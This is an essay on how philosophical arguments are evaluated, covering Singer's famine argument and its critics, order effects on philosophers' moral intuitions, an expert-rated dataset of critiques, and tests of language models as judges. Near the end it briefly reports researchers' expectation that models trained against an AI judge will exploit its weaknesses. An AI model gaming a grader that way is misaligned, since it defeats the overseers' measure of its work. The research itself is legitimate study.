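Rabern and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to build countermodels, using 100,000 examples. Its score on countermodels rose from 0% to 23%, but its accuracy in judging what follows from the premises fell from 36.7% to 32.0%. Adding training in translation lowered that accuracy to 21.3%, mostly because the model began producing long derivations without ever choosing an answer. Since practice in building countermodels may not improve a model's verdicts, a developer who wants the benefit of countermodels should require one with each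 rejection and have a solver check it.

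## Singer's famine argument: how much rests on premises and framing

By late 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Donors had given about £65 million, while keeping the refugees alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries act wrongly when they spend money on things they don't need instead of giving it to famine relief. With its unstated parts filled in, his argument runs roughly as follows:

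1. People are suffering and dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care, which is very bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do so.
3. By giving money to famine relief, we can prevent some of this suffering and death without sacrificing anything morally significant.
4. So we ought to give money to famine relief.

The step to line 4 looks like the routine application of a rule to a case, and most readers pass it at once. Timmerman, in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown* (2015), rejects the principle in line 2 but still calls Singer's argument valid. A much duller argument has the same form:

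1. Overdue library books are a nuisance.
2. If we can prevent a nuisance without sacrificing anything we care about, we ought to do so.
3. By setting reminders, we can prevent some overdue library books without sacrificing anything we care about.
4. So we ought to set reminders.

A step check has to give Singer's argument and the one about library books the same grade, even though the library-book argument would not inspire a movement. Singer's is one of the most widely read arguments in contemporary philosophy, and Luczak (2025) notes in *Rethinking Singer* that later versions of it helped start the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time.

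### A weak premise that asks for a lot

Singer stated the principle in two strengths.

| Version | What we must prevent | What excuses us | How much we must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | anything bad | having to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance | until giving more would cause us as much suffering as it relieved |
| Moderate | anything very bad | having to sacrifice anything morally significant | enough to slow down the consumer society and perhaps end it |

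Singer thinks the strong version is correct and that following it would leave donors living almost like the refugees. But he argues from the moderate version, because it is enough to show that ordinary spending is wrong. The strong version implies the moderate one, because someone who gives up nothing morally significant also gives up nothing comparable to a very bad event. The moderate version is therefore at least as likely to be true, and it gives fewer readers a reason to reject the argument.

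The wording also heads off objections. The principle requires us only to prevent what is bad, not to promote what is good. Singer counts doing something wrong in itself as a sacrifice, so a reader who thinks theft is always wrong doesn't have to worry that the principle would require her to steal for famine relief.

Luczak describes a more direct argument for the same conclusion. Its premises are that utilitarianism is true and that giving part of your wealth to an effective aid agency maximises expected well-being. Its steps would get the same grade, but it would persuade few people who weren't already utilitarians. Singer was a utilitarian when he wrote the paper, but he chose premises that non-utilitarians could accept.

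Singer's principle is easy to accept partly because he never defines "morally significant". If any loss of enjoyment counts as significant, line 2 requires very little, but line 3 is false for most donors, who would have enjoyed the new coat they gave up. If only serious losses count, line 3 is easy to defend, but line 2 becomes much more demanding. A reader who counts any loss in line 2 but only serious losses in line 3 will find both premises obvious, although the argument then equivocates. Singer's example, clothes that people buy to look well dressed rather than to keep warm, suits his argument because most readers will admit that such clothes don't matter much by either standard.

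The best-known part of the paper is a two-sentence example. If Singer passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning, he ought to wade in and pull the child out, even though his clothes will get muddy. Singer introduced the example as an application of his principle, but it has come to serve as the main evidence for the principle. Timmerman reconstructs the reasoning as an inference to the best explanation: we are sure that we ought to save the child, and the best explanation is that the principle is true.

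So the step that most persuades readers is missing from the numbered argument, and it isn't deductive. A narrower principle, such as a duty to rescue people we happen to find in sudden danger, would also explain our judgement about the pond. Someone who checked only the step to line 4 would never consider whether Singer's explanation is better.

### What the critics attack

According to Timmerman, most philosophers reject Singer's conclusion, and many do so simply because they think morality can't be that demanding. He points out that this doesn't refute the argument, because they still have to say which premise is false.

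Some libertarians reject the principle outright because they think we have a duty not to harm people but no duty to help them, even when helping would require almost no sacrifice. This position is hard to accept because it implies that a passer-by may leave the child in the pond to drown. Timmerman adds that Singer might reach his conclusion even if the libertarians were right, since people in rich countries contribute in many ways to the suffering of the very poor.

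Singer expected critics to say that his principle demands too much. He replied that when we are reluctant to face a conclusion, the fault may lie in our ordinary standards rather than in the argument, and that how people actually judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is true. His view was also less eccentric than it seemed in 1972, since he could quote Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance belongs by natural right to the poor.

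Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson raised a subtler version of the complaint. They argued that if we tell people they must refrain from murder and also give away everything they don't need, they may give up on morality and do neither. Singer thought this unlikely, and thought the stricter demand was worth the risk if it could end widespread starvation. He also observed that the objection concerns what we should demand of other people, which may differ from what we ourselves ought to do.

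Other critics accept the judgement about the pond but deny that famine is like it, because the child is close by and the refugees are thousands of miles away. Singer answered that any principle of impartiality rules out discriminating against people because they are far away. He allowed that distance could matter indirectly if we knew less about how to help distant people, but relief organisations already had experts on the spot. Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm, still think that distance matters in itself.

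The passer-by may also be alone, whereas millions of people could help the refugees. Singer thought he would obviously be no less obliged to save the child if he saw others standing around the pond doing nothing. He also considered the objection that if everyone gave as much as the principle seems to require, the relief fund would receive more than it could use and some of the sacrifice would be wasted. He replied that this could happen only if people were mistaken about what others were giving, because anyone who knows that others will contribute has less suffering left to prevent and so is obliged to give less.

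Other critics dispute line 3, which says that giving works. Some say that private charity lets governments avoid their responsibilities. Singer thought it more likely that a government would take a lack of donations as a sign that its citizens didn't care. Others say that famine relief only postpones starvation while populations grow. Singer accepted this worry but thought it changed only where the money should go, because a donor who believed it should support population control instead.

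Timmerman attacks the example itself. His character, Unlucky Lisa, learns that hackers will keep taking $200 from her bank account every five minutes until she comes to the bank in person. On the way she finds hundreds of ponds, each with a small child drowning in it. Pulling out one child takes five minutes, so each rescue costs her $200. Once she enters the bank, all the children still in the water will drown. The same thing happens every day for the rest of her life.

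Timmerman uses the wording from Singer's 2009 book, *The Life You Can Save*, on which it is wrong not to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything "nearly as important". Lisa would have to keep rescuing children until she had little left but basic necessities, and she could never rebuild her life. Timmerman thinks morality would allow her to stop the hackers in time to go to the theatre at least once in her remaining 80 years. Because the principle allows no exceptions, a single permissible visit is enough to refute it.

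The case also weakens the support the pond gives the principle. Readers of Singer's example assume that drowning children are rare, so they are judging one sacrifice, not the same sacrifice every day. The blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians makes a similar objection, with millions of drowning children and a rescuer who could spend her whole waking life pulling them out.

A utilitarian may answer that Lisa is obliged to keep going. Timmerman doesn't expect to convert them, but Singer set out to persuade readers who weren't utilitarians. Singer could also say that our reactions to strange cases are unreliable, since he distrusts such reactions in general. But that objection would apply equally to our reaction to the pond case, so if he used it to reject Timmerman's evidence against the principle, he would have to give up his own evidence for it.

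Singer's moderate principle has a better defence. Giving $200 for one rescue may not be a morally significant sacrifice, but a lifetime without books, art or a home of one's own surely is. If donors should consider the whole series of sacrifices rather than each one separately, the moderate principle allows Lisa her evening at the theatre. It would still require most people in rich countries to give far more than they do, but it doesn't help them decide which small luxuries add up to something significant.

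Logins replied to Timmerman in *Save the children!* (2016), and Timmerman answered each of his points in *Save (some of) the Children* (2018). Timmerman thought one of these points rested on a common misunderstanding of Singer's paper, so more than forty years after the paper appeared, philosophers still disagreed about what its argument was.

Critics also object that the argument leaves out the causes of poverty. Luczak cites philosophers who think that relying on charities may reinforce the economic structures that keep people poor, and others who consider institutional reform more important than aid. Singer said in 1972 that people should campaign for government aid as well as give, and that he would sympathise with someone who thought campaigning mattered more. But no line of the argument is about institutions, so a critic who considers them the main issue may be unable to identify a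 particular line as false.

### The order in which people read the cases

Singer's readers consider one child drowning in one pond. They might have found his principle less obvious if they had read about Lisa first. Philosophers often assume that their training protects them from such influences. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes this "expertise defence", according to which experiments with untrained people tell us little about professional philosophers' judgements.

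Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested the assumption with pairs of moral cases, including two about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. People tend to condemn pushing the man whichever case they read first. They tend to approve of diverting the boxcar if they read Switch first, but if they read Push first, they judge Switch more harshly to match. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people.

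The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect of achieving it. This could explain why diverting the boxcar is better than pushing the man. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read Switch first, but only 46% if they had read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a PhD and some expertise in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers chose principles to justify judgements that the order had already influenced.

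*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports a larger study, in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Besides the boxcar cases, some of which used a trapdoor instead of a push, participants read about disasters. In one, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 people for certain, while a riskier one has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same choice described by how many people will die.

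| Judgement | Group | Order or wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave both boxcar cases the same rating | Professors specialising in ethics | Switch first / Switch second | 26% / 56% |
| Gave both boxcar cases the same rating | Other philosophers | Switch first / Switch second | 42% / 52% |
| Chose the riskier programme | Philosophers | "saved" / "die" | 32% / 79% |
| Chose the riskier programme | Non-philosophers | "saved" / "die" | 43% / 83% |

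The specialists in ethics may not be more changeable than other philosophers, because this comparison included only 99 of them and the difference was not statistically significant. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that made the effects smaller. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions shifted about as much as the rest, and so did those who had to stop and reflect.

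The effect on principles did not replicate. This time 59% of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first, and 62% after reading it second, a difference that could easily be chance. Views did shift on a different principle, whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally. Of the philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read about the push. The evidence that order changes philosophers' beliefs about particular cases is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes their principles.

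Some of the changes may be reasonable. David Mandel has suggested that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, which would make the safe programme a better choice than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have had the same effect when participants read it second, and that experts, who know the numbers are meant to be exact, should have been less affected. The results matched neither prediction, although the researchers accept that there may be other rational explanations.

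It is less clear how much this matters for published philosophy. Even participants who had to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first boxcar case, while a philosopher may work on a paper for years. Schwitzgebel says in the comments on his post that he and Cushman took a preliminary look at papers on the boxcar cases and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's conclusion.

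In the same discussion, Michael Otsuka suggests that the order in which philosophers met the cases may have affected a whole literature. Thomson introduced a variant of Switch in which the side track loops back, so that the boxcar would still kill the five if the one person's body didn't stop it. Many moral philosophers think it permissible to divert the boxcar in this case too. Otsuka wonders whether they would think so if they had first met a looping case alongside one like Push. When he taught the cases to undergraduates in roughly that order, most of those who gave an opinion thought that killing the one person was wrong. A show of hands in a lecture is weak evidence, but the same question applies to Singer's pond, since generations of students have read about it before hearing about Lisa.

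### Mistakes in the steps

None of this makes the steps unimportant. Singer himself exposes a bad one in an argument that many donors would like to accept:

1. If everyone in my circumstances gave £5, there would be enough for the refugees.
2. There is no reason why I should give more than anyone else in my circumstances.
3. So I have no obligation to give more than £5.

Singer grants both premises. But line 1 describes what would happen *if* everyone gave £5, and line 3 leaves out that condition. The premises support only the conclusion that I would have no obligation to give more than £5 if everyone else gave £5. Most people won't, so this conclusion doesn't establish anything about what I owe. The mistake is easy to miss, and a reader who found it would learn something important about her obligations without changing her mind about any premise.

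Luczak finds a gap in Singer's own argument that critics had overlooked for half a century, often while praising the argument as valid. Singer's principle requires us to prevent the suffering but doesn't specify how. Giving money is only one way, and we could also volunteer, take help to people directly, donate blood or campaign for better policies.

The gap is easier to see in the argument about library books. Someone with a good memory returns her books on time without setting reminders, so all the premises can be true even though she has no duty to set them. To see the gap in Singer's argument, suppose that only one person is starving, and that you can save him either by paying an agency to feed him or by taking him some bread. If you take him the bread, you have done everything the principle requires without giving any money to famine relief. Line 4 is then false, although lines 1 to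 3 are true.

Luczak examines the versions of the argument that Singer has published since 1972. A version in *Practical Ethics* is valid once it includes the obvious premise that extreme poverty exists. But its conclusion is only that we ought to prevent some extreme poverty, which leaves open whether we ought to donate. To reach the conclusion that we ought to donate, Luczak adds the premise that we ought to help in the most effective way, and then argues against it. The premise would require someone who cares deeply about reforming unjust institutions to abandon that work whenever a donation would relieve more suffering. Following Bernard Williams, he thinks people would then have to give up commitments that make them who they are.

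A defender of Singer could close the gap more easily by instead adding the premise that, whatever else you do, some suffering will remain, and giving money to famine relief will be the only way you can prevent it without sacrificing anything morally significant. In the imaginary world this premise is false, because there is nobody left to feed. In the actual world it is true of a campaigner who spends her weekends lobbying and her spare money on clothes, unless she has some other way to turn that money into help. The principle then implies that she ought to give. Luczak would say that she may already have done enough, but that is now an objection to the principle rather than to the step.

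So the gap is real, but it may be easier to repair than van Inwagen's rule Beta, where checking the steps led to a better argument. In Singer's case, one has to choose between two added premises, one a demanding moral claim and the other mostly a claim about the world. A grader who added Luczak's premise without considering the other would make Singer's argument look more controversial than it has to be.

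As with Cleanthes' argument, what a grader includes in the reconstruction can also turn an objection to a step into an objection to a premise. Timmerman mainly objects to the *inference* from the pond case to the principle, but a grader who leaves the pond case out will record him as denying a premise.

### What counts as success

If nearly every philosophical argument has a premise that its opponents can reject, it is hard to say what a successful one would achieve. Van Inwagen counts an argument as successful if it could convert an audience of ideal agnostics, who are rational and open-minded but undecided, in an ideal debate against an equally capable opponent. He thinks that few philosophical arguments, if any, would meet this high standard. In *Persistent Philosophical Disagreement*, Daly calls him and William Lycan staunch pessimists about what philosophy has established, and quotes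 van Inwagen's claim that metaphysics has no established facts to teach except facts about what people have thought.

In *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath reject this standard. *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* (2017) defends van Inwagen against their objection, which it summarises as the claim that, for at least one argument that is a model of success, the idea of an ideal agnostic makes no sense. Edmund Gettier's 1963 attack on the view that knowledge is justified true belief can illustrate the objection. Suppose you read the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right. You have a true belief and a good reason for it, but you don't seem to know the time. A perfectly rational person who had thought hard about knowledge would presumably have come up with such a case already, and so would not be undecided. Gettier's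 argument would then have nobody to convert, however good it is.

In the introduction to his *Philosophical Papers* (1983), David Lewis held that critics hardly ever refute a philosophical theory conclusively, though he allowed that Gödel and Gettier might have done so. Usually the theory survives, but its defenders must accept certain consequences to keep it. Arguments help us find out what those consequences are, and people can reasonably disagree about which ones are worth accepting. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes a related position called equilibrism, which holds that philosophers should stop trying to produce arguments that would compel every rational person to agree.

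On Lewis's view, Singer's argument did well even though most philosophers reject its conclusion. Before 1972, someone could spend money on luxuries and think of charity as optional without defending much. Singer's readers have to deny a principle that sounds obvious, find a relevant difference between the refugees and the child in the pond, or give away a lot of money. Timmerman then made it harder to agree with Singer, since anyone who accepts the 2009 principle must also accept that Lisa may never go to the theatre. Validity matters here because readers can accept every premise of an invalid argument and still reject its conclusion.

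Chalmers attributes the slow progress of philosophy partly to how easily opponents can resist an argument with a strong conclusion. They can almost always reject one of its premises or steps without giving up much, so the argument leads to more sophisticated disagreement instead of agreement. Mathematicians can rarely do this. Philosophers who want to change this need premises that opponents can't deny without giving up a lot, and finding such premises is a different skill from reasoning correctly from them.

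Singer hoped to persuade anyone who accepted certain assumptions, a more modest goal than converting every ideal agnostic. He told readers who didn't think starvation was bad that they "need read no further". By that standard, other philosophers' rejection of his principle doesn't count against his argument, but the gap that Luczak found does, because it affects the readers who accept everything he asked them to assume.

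## Expert ratings of philosophical critiques

Timmerman attacked a premise of Singer's argument, and Luczak attacked a step. Experts can give an opinion on which critique did more damage to the argument, but there is no answer key to check them against. Cooper and colleagues, who hold that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, collected such opinions in a dataset. The version they described in September 2025 has 951 critiques of 442 texts, which they call positions. At least one expert rated each critique.

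The positions range from single statements to long essays, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The researchers adapted 168 of the positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums, and took 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers included many of these model-written critiques because their best automatic judges gave them conflicting ratings or high ratings, which were sometimes mistaken.

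Cooper and colleagues also claim that an argument is easier to evaluate when the surrounding debate is known, and that rating its separate qualities can be easier than rating it as a whole. In their example about utilitarianism, Bob could object that our intuitions about killing one person to save five seem to depend on more than the consequences. This objection is more central than his objection about infinite amounts of well-being, because it attacks the idea that only consequences matter. But it will always rely on intuition, while the objection about infinity can be made very hard to dispute.

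### The seven ratings

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | how much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
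| Dead weight | how much of it contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | how good it is, all things considered |

Centrality depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose an author argues that *X* is true, *Y* is true, and either one implies *Z*. If a critique refutes only *X*, *Y* still supports *Z*. If the author considers *X* and *Y* independent and gives each a probability of 50%, *Z* has a probability of 75%. Without *X*, that probability falls by a third, to 50%, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3. A critique that attacks both *X* and *Y* has a centrality of 1.

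Multiplying strength by centrality gives an estimate of how far the critique refutes the whole position. If the product is 0.25, a reader who had been certain of the position should now be 75% confident in it.

Cooper and colleagues compare raters only on the product of the centrality and strength ratings, because it is often unclear how to divide a critique's merits between the two. In their example, a critic argues that approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails an extremely important criterion. Suppose the system does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. If the critic's target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, the critique is central but weak, with ratings of perhaps 1 for centrality and 0.1 for strength. If the target is only the claim that approval voting meets this criterion,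 the critique is strong but peripheral, and the two ratings are reversed, so the product is still 0.1.

Under the other rating rules, adding a bad argument to a good one lowers a critique's correctness rating but usually not its strength rating. Raters should give no strength credit for an appeal to what most philosophers think. When a position is ambiguous, they should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. Critiques are rated for clarity partly because of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws nobody can locate.

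No rating records whether a critique attacks a premise or a step.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers think that claims about what *is* the case can never, by themselves, imply a claim about what *ought* to be. One position in the dataset offers a counterexample, slightly reworded here:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
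3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, lines 1 and 2 are purely descriptive, since one is a report of a belief and the other is a claim that some beliefs are true. Line 3 is a moral claim that follows from them.

Two of the critiques grant that the argument is valid but deny that it gets from "is" to "ought". One says that line 1 already contains an "ought". The other says that line 2 is implicitly a moral claim, because the argument works only if line 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it.

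Three experts gave the critique of line 1 overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the critique of line 2 ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1. The critique of line 1 fails because that line is only a claim about what someone believes. A person who thinks nobody is ever morally obliged to do anything can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes otherwise, but can't also agree that everything she believes is true.

A check of the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 would not help anyone choose between the critiques, because both accept it. The position as a whole can also be written as an argument:

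- (a) Lines 1 and 2 are descriptive.
- (b) Line 3 is moral.
- (c) Lines 1 and 2 imply line 3.
- (d) So descriptive claims can imply a moral claim.

This argument is valid too, and both critiques attack its premise (a).

A philosopher could still defend the position. Line 2 could be true of an aunt with no moral opinions, so it has a moral consequence only in combination with line 1. Whether it counts as descriptive depends on where one draws the boundary between "is" and "ought", and the agreement of three raters doesn't show that there is only one reasonable place to draw it.

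Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the critique of line 1 at 0.9. The critique fails because line 1 describes a belief. The model's written reasoning included this description of line 1, but also the claim that the belief's content covertly introduces an "ought". Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict without much thought. A few examples in the prompt could make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

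### How closely the experts agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues compute a loss, which is 0 when the ratings are identical. With |Δ| for the absolute difference between the two raters,

loss = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (strength × centrality)| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|.

If the human rater found the critique very unclear, only the clarity and overall ratings count. For the critique of line 1, Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73.

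Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same ones. The table compares their ratings with her first ratings and gives the loss of GPT-5, the best model in the study, on the same critiques.

| Second rater | Shared critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
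| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's ratings were clearly further from Cooper's than her colleagues' ratings were, though not by a huge margin. The gap might be smaller on an ordinary sample of critiques, since the researchers had chosen some of these because they confused automatic judges.

The four also rated a test set of 52 critiques, and two others rated part of it. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They had agreed to change a rating only in response to an argument, not because others had rated differently. Before the discussion, their losses against the group's final average were between 0.081 and 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. Afterwards, their losses were between 0.058 and 0.069.

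Some of this convergence may have been deference, despite the rule. But at least one rater, Cooper, moved much closer to the final average without any discussion. Her first ratings had a loss of 0.123 against that average, which fell to 0.077 when she rechecked most of them before seeing anyone else's. She could consult language models' verdicts while rechecking, but felt that they helped much less than looking again. Much of her initial distance from the group therefore seems to have come from oversights, not from a different philosophical outlook.

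After the discussion, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of one another on nearly every critique they had seriously disagreed about. Three large disagreements remained. In one, the raters read a text differently and still found each other's readings implausible.

Another critique addressed the position that lack of money doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Both have lived with the same constraint for practically their whole lives, so, according to the critique, it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, largely because the raters disagreed about how compelling the comparison was. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced such ratings, and that people's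 intuitions often match their views about the conclusion. Belief in a conclusion can similarly affect judgements of validity.

The third disagreement was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. One rater gave the critique 0.13 and another gave it 0.70. They disagreed about whether anyone who made such a proposal would obviously have known about this objection and decided that equality mattered more.

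Across the whole dataset, the hardest disagreements to resolve were mostly about interpretation. For example, the raters debated what the main conclusion of a blog post was, even though one of them, Oesterheld, had written it. They also disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume. In one case, the position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find that view plausible at first, but it faces well-known objections, and a rater who counts them against the critique has to give it a lower score.

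Raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still agreed closely about how strong the critique was, which fits the main thesis especially well. However, Cooper and colleagues didn't measure how much the same raters disagreed about the conclusions of all these positions, so their figures are evidence that experts can agree about arguments, but not of how much easier this is than agreeing about conclusions.

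The experts also had a lot in common. Only six people rated critiques, Cooper rated 946 of the 951, and the other main raters were her collaborators. They weren't told who or what had written a critique, but the style often made it obvious. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Raters with more varied views, such as a group including a Thomist and a Marxist, might have needed more than eight hours to agree about freedom and housing.

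Recruiting such a group would be expensive. In their release note, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the researchers report that rating one critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour. They also call the dataset "half-baked", but think its quality is very high by the standards of AI datasets.

### Language models as judges

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the better of two critiques of the same position. When a model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the two human ratings, so misranking two nearly equal critiques adds little error. GPT-5 had an average error of 0.080 and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Newer and larger models usually did better than older and smaller ones from the same company.

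Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers compared ten pairs of models with and without "thinking", the long reasoning that companies train models to do before they answer. Thinking lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left it unchanged in one. Most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error. For Opus 4.1 the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

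That would be discouraging for anyone who hopes that step grading in mathematics will also produce good judges of philosophy. But the baseline prompt already told models to think step by step, so the comparison was between ordinary written reasoning and a longer, specially trained kind. It doesn't show what would happen without any reasoning.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares ratings that models gave immediately with ratings they gave after writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error fell from 0.065 to 0.050, and that of the much smaller Qwen 3.6-27B fell from 0.108 to 0.100. The evaluation was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but reasoning seems to have improved the stronger model's ratings by a worthwhile amount.

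The same researchers trained the Qwen model on a few hundred expert ratings. Before training, the model overrated bad critiques more often when language models had written them. It gave at least 0.9 to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, but to only 10% of equally bad critiques by people. After training, it rated none of these critiques that highly. Fluent, confident prose may have misled the untrained model, but the researchers had also selected some of the bad model-written critiques because automatic judges overrated them.

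A judge could improve its ratings on this dataset just by learning to recognise styles, since the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. To test for this, they had the trained judge rate rewritten versions of the critiques, and it kept its advantage over the untrained one. In a follow-up on one portion of the data, longer training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053. The researchers next want to use such a judge to train models that write arguments, but they expect those models to exploit its weaknesses in many ways.

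By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests in a single score. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the score for judging critiques is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. The best models were well below that in August, though the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to approach it within about a year. On the combined index, Claude Opus 5 led with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

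Another test checks whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent, which doesn't require expert ratings of arguments. For example, a model shouldn't give "fish can suffer" a probability of 60% and "fish can suffer and have moral status" a probability of 70%, because the second claim can't be true unless the first is. Someone who doubts that fish can suffer can recognise this mistake as easily as anyone else. The index uses 567 consistency requirements of this general kind, which models generated and the researchers checked. Like the search for contradictions in Gödel's axioms, the test can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent without identifying which of them is false.

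### Premises or steps?

If the dataset recorded what each critique attacks, it could help measure how much of an argument's quality depends on its steps. It doesn't, so the table classifies the five critiques that the 2025 paper prints in full. The researchers did not make this classification.

| Position | Objection | Target | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt Dahlia | line 1 already contains an "ought" | premise | 0 to 0.05 |
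| Aunt Dahlia | line 2 is a moral claim | premise | 0.95 to 1 |
| Approval voting | voters still have to think strategically | premise | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| Money and freedom | people in the same state are equally free | premise | 0.35 to 0.78 |
| Ethnic quotas in housing | people may choose where to live | step | 0.13 to 0.70 |

Five examples can't establish a proportion, especially since the researchers printed two of them to illustrate disagreement. Some of the labels are also debatable. The critique of housing quotas accepts that mixing districts would spread tax revenue and improve public services, but denies that this is enough to justify moving people, so it attacks the step. If the argument had included the premise that the state should do whatever reduces inequality in this way, the same critique would attack a premise.

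The approval voting example shows why a correct critique can do little to weaken a position. One claim in the position is that approval voting lets people vote honestly without any strategy. In the critique, a voter named Alice likes candidates A and B almost equally and hates C. She would naturally vote for both A and B, but if C has no chance of winning, she should vote only for A so as not to help B. All four raters scored the critique's correctness at 0.96 or above but gave it only about 0.3 overall, mainly because the position also includes other advantages of approval voting, such as preventing similar candidates from splitting the vote.

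Checking the position's steps could not have predicted the ratings of the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, because both respond to the same valid argument. Checking the steps in the critiques themselves would have been more useful. The critique of line 2 relies on a valid inference: if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, and she believes that we ought to do something, then we ought to do it. The critique of line 1 argues that the line is itself moral because it mentions an "ought", which doesn't follow. A counterexample is a world in which Aunt Dahlia has her belief about Bertie but nobody has any obligations.

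Opus 4's mistake can be described as approving an invalid step, or as accepting the implicit premise that any claim which mentions an "ought" is a moral claim. Most people would reject that premise once they saw it written down, since it would count a historian's report of what the Victorians considered wrong as a moral judgement.

### Grading moral reasoning with checklists

Experts can also list in advance what good reasoning about a problem should contain. *MoReBench* (2025) does this for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with more than 23,000 criteria in total. A panel of 53 philosophy experts curated the benchmark, according to a summary by Scale, the AI data company whose researchers created it. Experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). A model's score is based on the weighted sum of the criteria its reasoning satisfies.

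According to *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which re-examines the benchmark, the criteria cover, among other things, whether a response identifies the relevant moral considerations, reasons clearly and logically, helps someone work through the dilemma and avoids harmful advice. On average, models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for harmless outcomes but only 47.9% of those for logical process.

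Scale uses "logical process" to mean combining different moral considerations and making reasonable trade-offs between them, so the low figure doesn't mean that half of the models' inferences were invalid. In one of the dilemmas, students rely so heavily on an AI chess tutor that they have stopped thinking for themselves, but cutting back its help might put them at a disadvantage in an important tournament. Scale criticises Gemini 2.5 Pro's response for mentioning the harm to learning and then skipping over it in the final answer. It praises GPT-5 mini's response for acknowledging the tension between the two interests and basing the rest of the reasoning on it.

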